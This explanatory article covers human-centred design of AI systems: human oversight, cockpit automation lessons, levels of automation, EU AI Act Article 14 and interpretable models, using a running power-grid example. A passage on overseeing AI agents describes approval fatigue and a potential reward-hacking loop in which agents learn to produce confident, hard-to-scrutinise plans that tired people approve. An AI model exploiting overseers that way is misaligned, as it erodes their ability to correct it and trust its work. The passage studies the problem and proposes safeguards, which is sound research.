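# Human-centred design of systems that contain AI: people in the loop, inspectable models and selective information

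## What the principles say and where they come from

Human-centred design of systems that contain AI divides work between software and a person who is responsible for the result. That person may be an air traffic controller, a clinician, an operator in a power grid's control room or an engineer who supervises software agents. Much of the approach comes from research on aircraft cockpits, where pilots have worked with increasingly capable automation for decades. Its four principles are that a person stays in the loop, designers prefer models that users can inspect, displays select and combine information to fit the situation, and the person and the machine learn each other's priorities.

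Suppose an operator is on shift in the control room of a high-voltage grid, and one transmission line is carrying more current than its rating allows. The excess current heats the conductor, which lengthens and sags. If nothing changes, the line may touch a tree, or a protective relay may disconnect it. Its load will then shift at once onto neighbouring lines, which may overload too. The operator has two pieces of software. One is a predictive model that uses the line's loading, the weather and the age of the equipment to compute the probability that the line will drop out within half an hour. The other searches through possible circuit breaker positions and proposes a switching action that would reroute some of the power.

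A person is in the loop when a consequential action happens only after a person has decided on or approved it. Here, no breaker moves until the operator accepts the proposal. If the tool moved the breakers by itself while the operator watched and could intervene, the operator would be on the loop.

A model is inspectable if its intended user can read and follow the full rule that turns its inputs into an output. The failure model would qualify if it were a short table of points, say two for loading above 110 per cent, one for still air and one for an old joint, with a failure rate beside each total. The operator could add up the points by hand and also notice that the table has no entry for the grass fire burning under the line. A neural network with millions of numerical weights would be an opaque model, because the operator could not follow the computation even with every weight on the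 screen. Engineers often pair such a network with a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. A second program might vary the network's inputs one at a time, record how far the prediction moves, and report that wind speed mattered most this evening.

Selective aggregation means filtering, ranking, grouping or summarising information according to the operator's current situation and task. On a power grid, one overload can set off dozens of alarms. A display built on this principle, such as the design grid operators call hypervision, would group alarms that share a cause under one heading and show the time remaining and the possible remedies beside it.

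In mutual learning of priorities, the machine estimates what the person values while the person learns what the machine optimises and where it fails. If the switching tool ranks its proposals by how much energy they waste, the operator may keep rejecting the top one because it would leave a hospital on a single cable. After enough rejections, the tool could estimate how much waste the operator will accept to keep the hospital's second supply. The operator would learn that the tool's formula doesn't account for hospitals.

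### Billings and the cockpit

Most of the reasoning behind these principles appears in the work of Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) took up a complaint from the Air Transport Association, the trade body of the American airlines, that the industry had no scientifically based philosophy for deciding which tasks to give the machine and which to give the pilot. Accident rates had held steady or fallen for two decades, but Billings was worried about a newer class of accident that arose from the interaction between crew and automation. In 1985, for instance, an engine on a China Airlines 747 lost power during automated flight. Rudisill recounts in *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems* that the automation compensated until it reached the limits of its control, and the aircraft then went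 into an uncontrolled dive before the pilot managed to disengage the automation and recover. The crew had not seen the loss of control approaching because the automation's compensation hid it.

Billings starts from US regulations, which make the pilot in command responsible for the safety of the flight and grant nearly unlimited authority to match. He treats this responsibility as an axiom and concludes that the human operator must be in command. He also argues that automation fails, often in ways nobody predicted, and that someone has to take over when it does. He adds that people can cope with events no designer foresaw, which in 1991 computers could do only in narrow, well-understood domains. That last argument is weaker now. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, lists some adaptability to unpredictable environments among the features that separate AI from older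 automation, but still holds that people should keep the final decision. For AI, then, the case for human command depends more on responsibility and the fallibility of machines than on a fixed list of things only people can do.

Billings derives six corollaries from command, some of which match the four principles more closely than others. One is that operators must be involved to command effectively, meaning that they have an active role with meaningful tasks. The principle of keeping a person in the loop comes from this corollary. To maintain involvement, Billings suggests management by consent, where the automation waits for approval, over management by exception, where it proceeds unless the pilot objects. He concedes that nobody yet knew how to keep consent from becoming perfunctory. An operator who has approved forty sound switching actions in a row may give the next one very little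 thought.

Involvement in turn requires information. Billings anticipates selective aggregation when he writes that less information is generally better than more, provided it is the right information for the circumstances. The aim is situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and expecting what comes next. A person can perceive something without understanding it. When an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992, killing 87 people, the crew had a display reading "3.3" in front of them. Rudisill explains that in the usual mode this would have meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 1,000 feet per minute, but in the mode then active it meant 3,300 feet per minute.

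The operator must also be able to monitor the automation. This requires the automation to be predictable, because a pilot can recognise a fault only as a departure from familiar behaviour. These two corollaries are the closest to the preference for inspectable models, but an opaque model with a long and steady record might satisfy them, since Billings wants pilots to know what a system is for and to have seen it behave consistently. He separately asks that systems be comprehensible, largely because pilots cannot remember all the ways rarely used modes interact.

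When automation is usually reliable, pilots can come to over-rely on it, accepting its output when it is wrong and their own judgement would have been better. Billings advises designers to assume that pilots will rely on reliable automation, "because they will". He describes two accidents, at Detroit and Dallas, in which a device meant to warn of a wrongly configured aircraft gave no warning, and the crews had apparently skipped the check that would have revealed the problem. Such devices began as a second line of defence, but he suggests that after long dependable service, crews may have come to treat them as the first. In 2013, a working group on flight-deck automation, cited in *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), reported that pilots still sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene.

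Billings's remaining corollaries are that the automation should monitor the operator, because people err as well, and that each party should know what the other intends. Monitoring fails without knowledge of intent, because a computer cannot otherwise distinguish a pilot who has decided to do nothing from one who has failed to act. In routine flight, pilots declare their intent through the flight plan, which they file with controllers and enter into the aircraft's computer. Emergencies disrupt this arrangement. In one study that Billings cites, the handling of an in-flight emergency led to a further problem in about a third of cases, and he thought better communication of intent would probably have prevented some of these. Both corollaries point towards mutual learning of priorities, but Billings had in mind declared plans and error checks, which fall well short of a machine inferring a person's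 values from a series of refusals.

*Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (Billings, 1996) related the accumulated incidents to the automation's complexity, autonomy and opacity, to poor feedback, and to coupling, where a change in one part of a system alters another. In the book that followed, Billings argued that the same problems exist in other highly dynamic domains. By 2003 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had turned several of his corollaries into rules. *Automation*, a chapter of the FAA's human factors design standard, requires designers to keep the user in command, provide active and meaningful tasks, and make system behaviour predictable. It also advises against automation that can veto the user's actions and cannot be overridden, except where the user has too little time to decide.

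### Architectures and loops

A system's architecture is how it divides tasks between people and AI components, and how information and authority pass between them. The common terms for describing it are based on the idea of control as a loop of observing, deciding and acting. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) defines a person as in the loop when no action goes ahead without their approval, on the loop when they receive updates and give guidance while an agent acts independently, and out of the loop when the agent works alone after, at most, some initial guidance. Requiring approval suits discrete actions with long gaps between them, such as most planned switching on a grid.

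People use terms such as "human in the loop" loosely. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *Preposition Salad*, argue that this inconsistency makes it unclear what kind of oversight people intend. In an earlier talk, Singh and Szajnfarber (2023) showed people applying "human in the loop" to autonomous vehicles, missile defence and email filters. Their clearest contrast is between two modes of the Patriot missile system, which fires only if the operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode but fires unless the operator overrides it in automatic mode.

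Their taxonomy sorts systems into three families: people supervising AI, people and AI working as a team, and AI supervising people. It divides these into eleven architectures, where earlier usage had two broad concepts. The third family, which is easy to overlook, covers Billings's demand that automation monitor the operator. On the grid, it would include software that checks the operator's switching commands and blocks any that would black out a district. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that in several systems labelled human-in-the-loop, the person is actually in control and the AI plays the supporting part, so an evaluation that measures mainly the model's performance misses much of what determines the result.

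In *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, Singh and Szajnfarber compared some of these arrangements by simulating troops crossing a mined area. An AI classifier took one minute to judge each stretch of path, and a human expert took thirty. In the mixed architecture, a person spent five minutes reviewing the classifier's confidence and sent doubtful stretches for reanalysis.

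| Architecture | Average crossing time | Average mines hit |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75.6 minutes | 0.26 |
| AI with human approver | 101.8 minutes | 0 |
| Human experts alone | 212 minutes | 0 |

The mixed arrangement looks very good here, partly because of the simulation's assumptions. The simulated experts never led the troops onto a mine, and the simulated approver followed a fixed rule about confidence, unaffected by haste or boredom.

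*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes "in" from "on" the loop more sharply by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. A person is in the loop if the process yields no decision without their contribution, and on the loop if it would run to completion anyway but they can redirect it. The answer depends on which decision is being considered, and the same person can hold both roles. The grid operator is in the loop for the tool's switching proposals. A protective relay, however, disconnects a line faster than anyone could react, so people influence it through thresholds that engineers set beforehand, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory control.

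### Levels and stages of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had already divided the ground more finely in 1978, in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Their scale has ten levels. In the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens used in 2000, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
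3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program so determines.
10. It decides and acts alone, without regard to the person.

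Baum and Laux point out that the step from level 5 to level 6 reverses what the tool does when the operator doesn't respond. If a grid operator is busy, a level 5 tool leaves the breakers where they are, while a level 6 tool moves them. Neither default is safe in itself, because an overloaded line keeps heating while the level 5 tool waits for an answer.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split a system's work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) and let each have its own level of automation, because one number cannot describe a whole system. In the control room, sensors acquire the line's current and temperature with no human help, and the failure model does much of the analysis. The switching tool only suggests a decision, and once the operator has approved it, a computer may operate the breakers in the right order. Of the principles, selective aggregation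 applies mainly to the first two stages, approval comes between deciding and acting, and the question of inspectable models arises wherever a model analyses or recommends. To choose the levels, the researchers proposed looking first at the effects on the person, including workload, situation awareness and loss of skill, and then at the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its errors.

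### Advice that needs testing

These principles are design advice, and their effects have to be tested. Billings called many elements of his document arguable. He drew heavily on accidents, incident reports and field studies, which can show how a design failed but seldom whether a different one would have done better. Sensible expectations about automation have also proved wrong before. Designers expected computerised cockpits to reduce pilots' workload. Rudisill reports that they did so in cruise, when there was little to do, but often increased it during approach and landing, when crews had to reprogram the flight computer. The FAA standard accordingly requires tests with representative users in a realistic setting before a new system goes into service.

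One dispute over these principles is whether a person should approve every important action. Some readings of legal oversight duties suggest so, but automation can erode the skills that oversight needs, an irony that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Researchers also disagree about whether inspectable models sacrifice accuracy, whether a well-tested opaque model would serve the operator better, and whether seeing a model's reasons helps people make better decisions. A display that filters information may hide the one item that mattered, and a machine that learns an operator's priorities may also learn the operator's bad habits. A further question is how often people in the loop catch the machine's errors.

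## Must a person approve every important decision?

The utility could stop requiring the operator to approve each of the switching tool's proposals. Instead, it could test the tool thoroughly, let it switch by itself within set limits, and have an engineer review the logs every week. Some researchers think this would remove the only safeguard that copes with surprises. Others doubt that the operator's approval was ever much of a safeguard, and think relying on it has discouraged organisations from building better ones.

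### The case for keeping a person in command

*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, makes an argument similar to Billings's argument from responsibility, but about AI in general. The person is the pilot, who makes the critical decisions and can hand tasks to the software or take them back. The article concedes that this won't always give better results, because machines may be more accurate at some predictive and diagnostic tasks. It still favours human command because this makes clear who is responsible for consulting the best information and thinking through the consequences. On this view, the operator should stay in command even if the switching tool usually makes better choices.

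Another argument is that models fail in ways their designers didn't expect. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (Cummings, 2023) describes neural networks as brittle, meaning that they work well in narrow applications but can struggle with data that differ even slightly from their training data. Suppose the failure model was trained on data from ten mild summers, and the grid is now in its first week of extreme heat without wind. The model will still produce a probability, and it may look just like one the operator could trust. The relationships a model learned can also change over time, which engineers call concept drift. If the utility has replaced most of its old joints, the age of a line may no longer predict failure as it did in the records.

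When engineers overestimate a model, they leave what Cummings calls a latent functionality gap. Some task turns out to need a person, but nobody planned for it, and the person may lack the time or information to do it. Cummings lists fourteen considerations for engineers writing a system's requirements, including where the AI is brittle, what new tasks this creates for people, how time pressure affects their decisions, and which critical decisions need a backup. Engineers should also weigh the AI's brittleness against human biases before deciding whether people and machines should share a task or have separate ones. None of the fourteen requires a person to approve every action. Cummings's argument supports giving people a planned role, such as approving decisions, and adequate resources for it.

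People may also know things that the machine doesn't. The operator may have heard by telephone that a repair crew is standing beside a line the tool recommends energising, or that the hospital's backup generator has been dismantled. The software could use both facts if someone had entered them, but operators will keep learning facts that nobody thought to enter. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, report a similar hope in the literature that people will be better at judging unusual cases and applying social norms.

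The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman treats automation and human control as two separate quantities, whereas on a single scale such as Sheridan and Verplank's, each step towards automation takes some control away from the person. He argues that a good design can have a high degree of both. For example, a switching tool might search millions of breaker positions while the operator sets its goals, rules out certain actions and compares the remaining candidates. Shneiderman also dislikes talk of "the loop". According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), he would rather put the computers in the loop and the people at the centre.

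Shneiderman's claim leaves open how many actions a person should approve. An operator who sets firm limits at the start of a night shift may have more control over what happens than one who presses "accept" two hundred times.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They give four conditions, all of which they consider necessary for a person to reduce risk.

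The first is causal power, meaning that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The operator has it if pressing "reject" stops the switching command and another remedy is available, such as reducing the output of a power station. A disconnected stop button gives only what the researchers call a pseudo-option, and so does an organisation that ignores objections. An unattractive option still counts as real. But if the proposal arrives twenty seconds before a relay disconnects the line, the operator may have time only to refuse it.

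Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to choose well. The operator needs to know how long the line can carry the load, how the proposed switching would affect neighbouring lines, and that the tool ranks options by how much energy they waste. The operator doesn't need perfect knowledge of the tool. It would be enough to know that it does not account for the hospital, without knowing how its search works.

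Self-control is the ability to choose any available action and carry it out. Exhaustion or boredom can remove this ability. Sterz and colleagues count oversight as ineffective if the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander, however conscientious the overseer is. A night shift with one real decision in eight hours comes close to being that uneventful. Speed alone doesn't rule out self-control, and they would say that someone who slams a stop button by reflex has it.

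Finally, the person needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving suitable weight to other interests. A utility could undermine this by paying operators a bonus for low energy losses, or by requiring a written report only after rejections. An operator with doubts at the end of a shift might then accept. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying, motivating work would make good intentions more likely, though designers can't exclude people with bad ones.

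According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so their account of effectiveness amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This complicates the argument from responsibility, because an operator without power, knowledge or self-control isn't morally responsible on this account, even if the job description assigns them responsibility. The researchers warn that legal responsibility may differ. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment that found something similar in people's perceptions. Participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crashed felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than participants who had one. These feelings don't show whether a real choice makes people better at preventing crashes.

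The conditions are deliberately vague about how much knowledge or power is enough, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. They also describe the person overseeing the system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) instead judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An operator could be alert, informed, well-meaning and able to act, and still miss a bad proposal. The four conditions are most useful for finding what is wrong with an arrangement. To learn whether an improvement worked, the utility would have to count the errors that still got through.

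### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes effective oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers, the organisations that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively and thereby prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues quote the text as the European Parliament approved it in 2024. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

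- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

A separate article requires organisations that deploy the systems to give overseers the competence, training, authority and support they need. The duties therefore fall mostly on organisations. The developer of the switching tool would have to explain the limits of the failure model and provide a way to reject proposals. The utility would have to train the operator and make it acceptable to reject them. The developer would also have to work out what a safe halt is, because a line keeps heating after the software stops.

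None of these five points requires a person to approve each output. An operator who watches the tool and can stop it might satisfy all five, provided there is time to react.

The list matches the four conditions fairly well, except that it barely covers intentions. Sterz and colleagues still find it uneven. It includes both a concrete feature, a stop button, and an open-ended requirement to understand the system's limits, and it singles out over-reliance from a long list of human biases. It also mentions the system's output but not its input. This omission could matter a great deal in the control room, because a sound model will give bad advice if its weather feed is three hours old. European standards bodies are supposed to fill in the details, but the courts will ultimately decide whether an arrangement is effective.

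These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including safety components in the electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

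### Bainbridge's ironies

The case against relying on the operator is older than machine learning. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) explains that the remaining tasks may not form a coherent or satisfying job. They include taking over when the automation fails, which is often the hardest task.

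Before the switching tool arrived, the operator might have dealt with several small overloads in a week. These were easy, but they gave the operator some practice and a sense of how that part of the grid behaved. Now the tool deals with them, and the operator receives only the cases it can't solve, with less recent practice and perhaps without having followed the events that led up to them. Bainbridge therefore thought the operator's contribution might become more crucial as a control system became more advanced. In the same year, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

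Defenders of human command can accept much of this. Management by consent gives the person an active part, and airlines use simulated faults to maintain pilots' skills. Bainbridge also discussed ways to ease the problems while leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. Her argument is a stronger objection to having a person only watch than to having a person decide. But this difference shrinks as the tool improves, because a long run of sound proposals can lead people to approve them with little thought, as Billings feared.

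### Mandated oversight and misplaced blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) criticises policies that require such oversight. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found calls to restrict fully automated decisions and preserve human discretion. Green argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence doesn't support this. One practical reason is that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to a remark by Green cited in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

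Green also thinks that the policies do harm by helping to legitimise bad algorithms. Suppose a welfare agency buys a program that wrongly flags honest claimants as fraudsters. When critics object, the agency can reply that a caseworker makes every final decision. The program stays in use, and the caseworker takes the blame for its errors, while the vendor and the managers who bought it avoid much of the scrutiny. Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing" for giving a person a nominal role to make a system look good, and they point to a legal incentive for it. Some protections in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so adding a person may exempt a system from them.

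The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern of blame the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) connects Elish's work with a long-standing problem in accident investigation. In hindsight, investigators can easily see what the operator should have done, and they pay less attention to what seemed reasonable given the displays, time and instructions the operator had. If the grid blacks out after an operator accepts a bad proposal, the log will record the operator's name and the time of the click, but probably not the utility's earlier decision to save money on testing.

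On Sterz and colleagues' account, some of these operators were never morally responsible, since they lacked the power or knowledge to prevent the failure. Blaming them is unfair, but it still happens. The researchers resist the conclusion that oversight is useless, citing studies in which operators did identify errors in automated systems. Before judging oversight useless, they would ask whether the four conditions held.

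A grid operator may also be better placed to catch mistakes than many of the overseers Green has in mind. Someone who sees five proposals in a shift and can check each against independent instruments has a real chance of finding an error. Green would shift the burden of proof to organisations, so that any organisation wanting credit for human oversight should have evidence that its particular form works.

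### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Software agents are harder to oversee because they take many steps, often faster than anyone can review them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing such agents damages the abilities people need to oversee them.

Suppose an engineer supervises an agent that writes control software for the grid. The engineer is both a user who wants the code finished and an overseer who is supposed to slow things down when necessary. The agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and edits, and keeps asking for permission to continue. After enough requests, the engineer may develop approval fatigue and stop reading them closely. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assuming that code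 was correct if it passed its tests. The engineer also writes less code by hand and starts to lose the skill needed to spot subtle faults, which makes later approvals even less reliable.

Language-model agents add a feedback loop that Bainbridge couldn't have had in mind. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and may count a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired people approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, training on those approvals will produce more such plans, which are harder to scrutinise. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers intended, and here the weak point in the scoring is the person. A vendor could create the same problem on the grid by retraining the switching tool on every acceptance, including those made at four in the morning.

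Some parts of this argument have better support than others. Approval fatigue and loss of practice fit with decades of research on automation. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as potential, and they don't report a deployed system in which anyone has measured the whole cycle. Some of their evidence on cognitive decline comes from people who weren't overseeing AI, such as initial findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The findings make it plausible that agents weaken their overseers, but they don't show how quickly this happens or whether practice could reverse it.

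People may adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas a person overseeing an agent must authorise its actions while following a plan in progress. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. That doubt is reasonable for the next few years, but weaker when applied to what trained professionals could eventually learn.

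Critics partly agree that better interfaces might help, but they object that explanations can mislead or sway the people who read them, and that no interface can fix the fatigue of a twelve-hour shift. They also doubt that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, arguing that nobody has yet demonstrated alignment of that quality and that models trained on human preferences inherit the weaknesses of the people who supply them.

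They still think a person should supervise agents during operation, because no test can cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. They propose ways to preserve the supervisor's judgement. A supervisor could record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, review related actions as a batch, or regularly do the work without AI. Managers could rotate people between tasks and avoid appointing a supervisor who benefits when the agent's work is approved.

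They also suggest planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them. A utility could do this with bad switching proposals, as long as its software kept any accepted one from reaching a real breaker. The tests would produce useful evidence but also let managers monitor their staff, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that employers might misuse the results. People may also dislike the added effort, since early evidence suggests that users prefer systems that do less to curb their over-reliance.

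### Alternatives to approving every action

Green would replace mandated human oversight with institutional oversight, in two stages. First, a government agency must justify using an algorithm at all and supply evidence for any form of human oversight it proposes. The public then reviews this justification through a democratic process, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only if the public approves. For the switching tool, the first stage might mean replaying several years of recorded overloads to compare the tool alone, operators alone, and operators with the tool.

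Cummings gives reasons to doubt that such tests would be enough. Industry and government have no agreed standard for testing systems that contain AI, developers update their software constantly, and nobody knows how far simulation can replace real-world trials. A tool that passed in March might behave differently after an update in June. But if the utility can't predict when the tool will fail, it also can't be sure that the operator will recognise the failure. Green's rule would then count against using the tool for that task, with or without an approver.

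Review by an institution can determine who has authority during a shift and find patterns that no operator would notice in that time, though it can't save a line that is overloaded now. An engineer with six months of logs might discover that the tool keeps shifting load onto the same ageing transformer, although each proposal looked harmless when the operator approved it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look at performance over days or weeks and may retrain or redesign the system. They add a third layer for compliance with laws and contracts. They see these layers as working together, so that the person in the control room is no longer the only safeguard.

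Hard limits are rules that the machine cannot break. Dobbe takes this approach from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Designers identify hazards, which are states the system should never enter, and turn each one into a constraint on how the system works or how people use it. Dobbe criticises ordinary machine learning for combining many dangers into one quantity in its objective. Training may make a dangerous output less likely but can't rule it out. The utility could therefore put an interlock between the tool and the breakers to block any command that would leave the hospital on a single cable, even if the tool had scored that command as the best available.

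A hard limit protects only against hazards someone foresaw. It may also block the right action in an emergency, such as when cutting one of the hospital's cables is the only way to prevent a regional blackout. The utility could let an operator override the limit, but then the decision depends on a person again. This seems defensible to me only if overrides are rare enough to get the operator's full attention and the operator has time to consider them.

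The remaining alternative is to let the tool act alone within set limits and require a person's approval outside them. The utility might allow automatic switching on local lines, in ordinary weather, when the action is easy to reverse. Mitchell and colleagues favour such limits because they save human attention for decisions that need it.

A model's uncertainty can also help determine which decisions a person should make. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which a model outputs a set of candidate answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. In some tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they chose from such a set.

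It is hard to know when the system has left its domain. Conformal prediction's guarantee depends on new cases resembling those used to calibrate it, so it may fail in the same unprecedented heat that makes the failure model unreliable. Bainbridge's problem also applies, because the operator sees only the difficult cases. A utility can make the boundary easier to detect by defining it with things it can measure independently, such as temperature, voltage and the number of customers affected. It can reduce Bainbridge's problem by giving operators regular practice and by having a fallback that keeps the grid stable for a while if nobody responds.

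With these alternatives available, the dispute is more about how much protection human approval adds than about whether people should have any control. Suppose the tool makes 1,000 proposals a year, of which 10 are bad. The operator rejects 6 of the bad ones and mistakenly rejects 20 sound ones. Ignoring the time spent on review, approval is worthwhile if carrying out a bad proposal is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as refusing a sound one. If the operator catches only one bad proposal and still rejects 20 sound ones, it must be more than 20 times as harmful. A blackout might well be that much worse than a needless refusal, so even a weak check could be worth having.

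Green's second objection changes this calculation. If the utility accepts a tool that makes 20 bad proposals instead of 10 because an operator will review them, the operator must catch more than half of the 20 to let fewer through than the better tool would with no approver. The two sides therefore disagree about facts, namely what share of the bad proposals a person still catches after months of mostly sound ones, and how far better working conditions can raise that share.

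## The case for inspectable models

An operator's ability to catch bad proposals depends partly on what there is to check. If the failure model shows the operator nothing but a 40 per cent chance that the line will drop out, the operator can compare the figure with experience but can't see where it came from. The utility could add a program that explains the figure or use a model simple enough to read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues for the readable model whenever the stakes are high in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

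### Why a separate explanation can mislead

Rudin's main point is that a post-hoc explanation is usually a second model that approximates the original, opaque one. If the two matched in every case, the utility could use the explanation and discard the original. So if the utility still needs the original, the explanation must differ from it in some cases. If they agree in 90 per cent of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the operator can't tell which cases those are.

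This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a whole model, and weaker against a report on a single output. For example, a program can rerun the failure model with average wind and show the new probability. The result is a true fact about the model, but only about the effect of that one change.

An explanation can predict a model's output well and still give the wrong reasons for it. Courts in the United States use a commercial tool called COMPAS to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS, found that the approximation depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an approximation could use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS computes without it.

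Other explanations are accurate but leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a neural network's answer. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight almost the same parts of a photograph of a dog. A user learns which parts of the image mattered but not how the network used them.

Opacity also makes it hard to add outside knowledge. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. With a readable model they could see the omission, as the grid operator could see that the table had no entry for a grass fire. Clerical errors are also more likely when a model has many inputs, and COMPAS needs more than 130. If staff mistype 1 per cent of them independently, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one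 error, compared with about 5 per cent for a form with five inputs.

COMPAS is an awkward example, however, because Rudin counts secret formulas as black boxes along with complicated ones, and she notes that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Its failings are therefore better evidence for disclosure and short forms than against neural networks. Rudin also grants that explanations can expose some faults. A neural network for reading chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which described the equipment rather than the patient, and she thinks even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this. She objects to settling for an explanation when a readable model would suffice.

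*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) recommends several families of model whose whole calculation a person can follow, for use in high-stakes decisions based on tables of data. It does not require such models for low-stakes uses such as advertising, or for tasks where a person can easily check the result, such as outlining the chambers of the heart on a scan.

### Decision trees

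A decision tree is a branching series of questions. For the overloaded line, the first question might be whether the load is above 90 per cent of the rating. If not, there is no warning. If so, the next question is whether the wind is low, and a yes triggers the warning. If the wind is normal, the last question is whether a parallel line is out of service, and again a yes triggers the warning. The operator reads the tree by following one path from the top to one of its four end points, called leaves.

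An algorithm that fits a tree has to choose the questions, their order and any thresholds. The classic method, CART, dates from 1984 and is greedy. It finds the question that best separates failures from non-failures, splits the records, and repeats this within each group. Afterwards it prunes branches that add little. It never replaces a poor early question, so the tree may be larger and less accurate than necessary.

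Newer methods judge the tree as a whole. They look for the tree that minimises

error + λ × number of leaves

where error is the share of training records that the tree gets wrong, and λ is the price of an extra leaf. If λ is 0.01, a leaf is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible trees to try them all, so algorithms such as GOSDT prove that whole groups of trees can't contain the best one and skip them. On a classic test data set called Monk 2, CART built a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69.4 per cent of new cases correctly. GOSDT built one with nine leaves that classified 73.2 per cent correctly. That is a single data set, but it shows that a bad result from a tree may be the fault of the fitting method. The search is expensive, and in 2021 the best methods needed up to about ten minutes for a few thousand records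 with tens of yes-or-no variables.

Decision trees are a good choice when causes combine in complicated ways, for example if one type of joint fails only in wet weather and only after a recent repair.

### Scoring systems

A scoring system adds up a few whole numbers. The utility could replace the tree with this table:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Load above 90 per cent of rating | 3 |
| Parallel line out of service | 2 |
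| Low wind | 1 |

A total of 4 or more triggers a warning. Wind is in the table because moving air cools the conductor.

This evening the load is high and the recorded wind is low, so the score is 4 and the warning appears. But the operator knows that the wind sensor broke this morning. Without the point for low wind, the score would be 3 and the warning wouldn't appear. The wind may really be low, so the line may still be in danger, but the operator now knows to check the wind and can telephone a nearby substation. If the parallel line were also out of service, the score would be 6 with the wind point and 5 without it, so the warning would appear either way.

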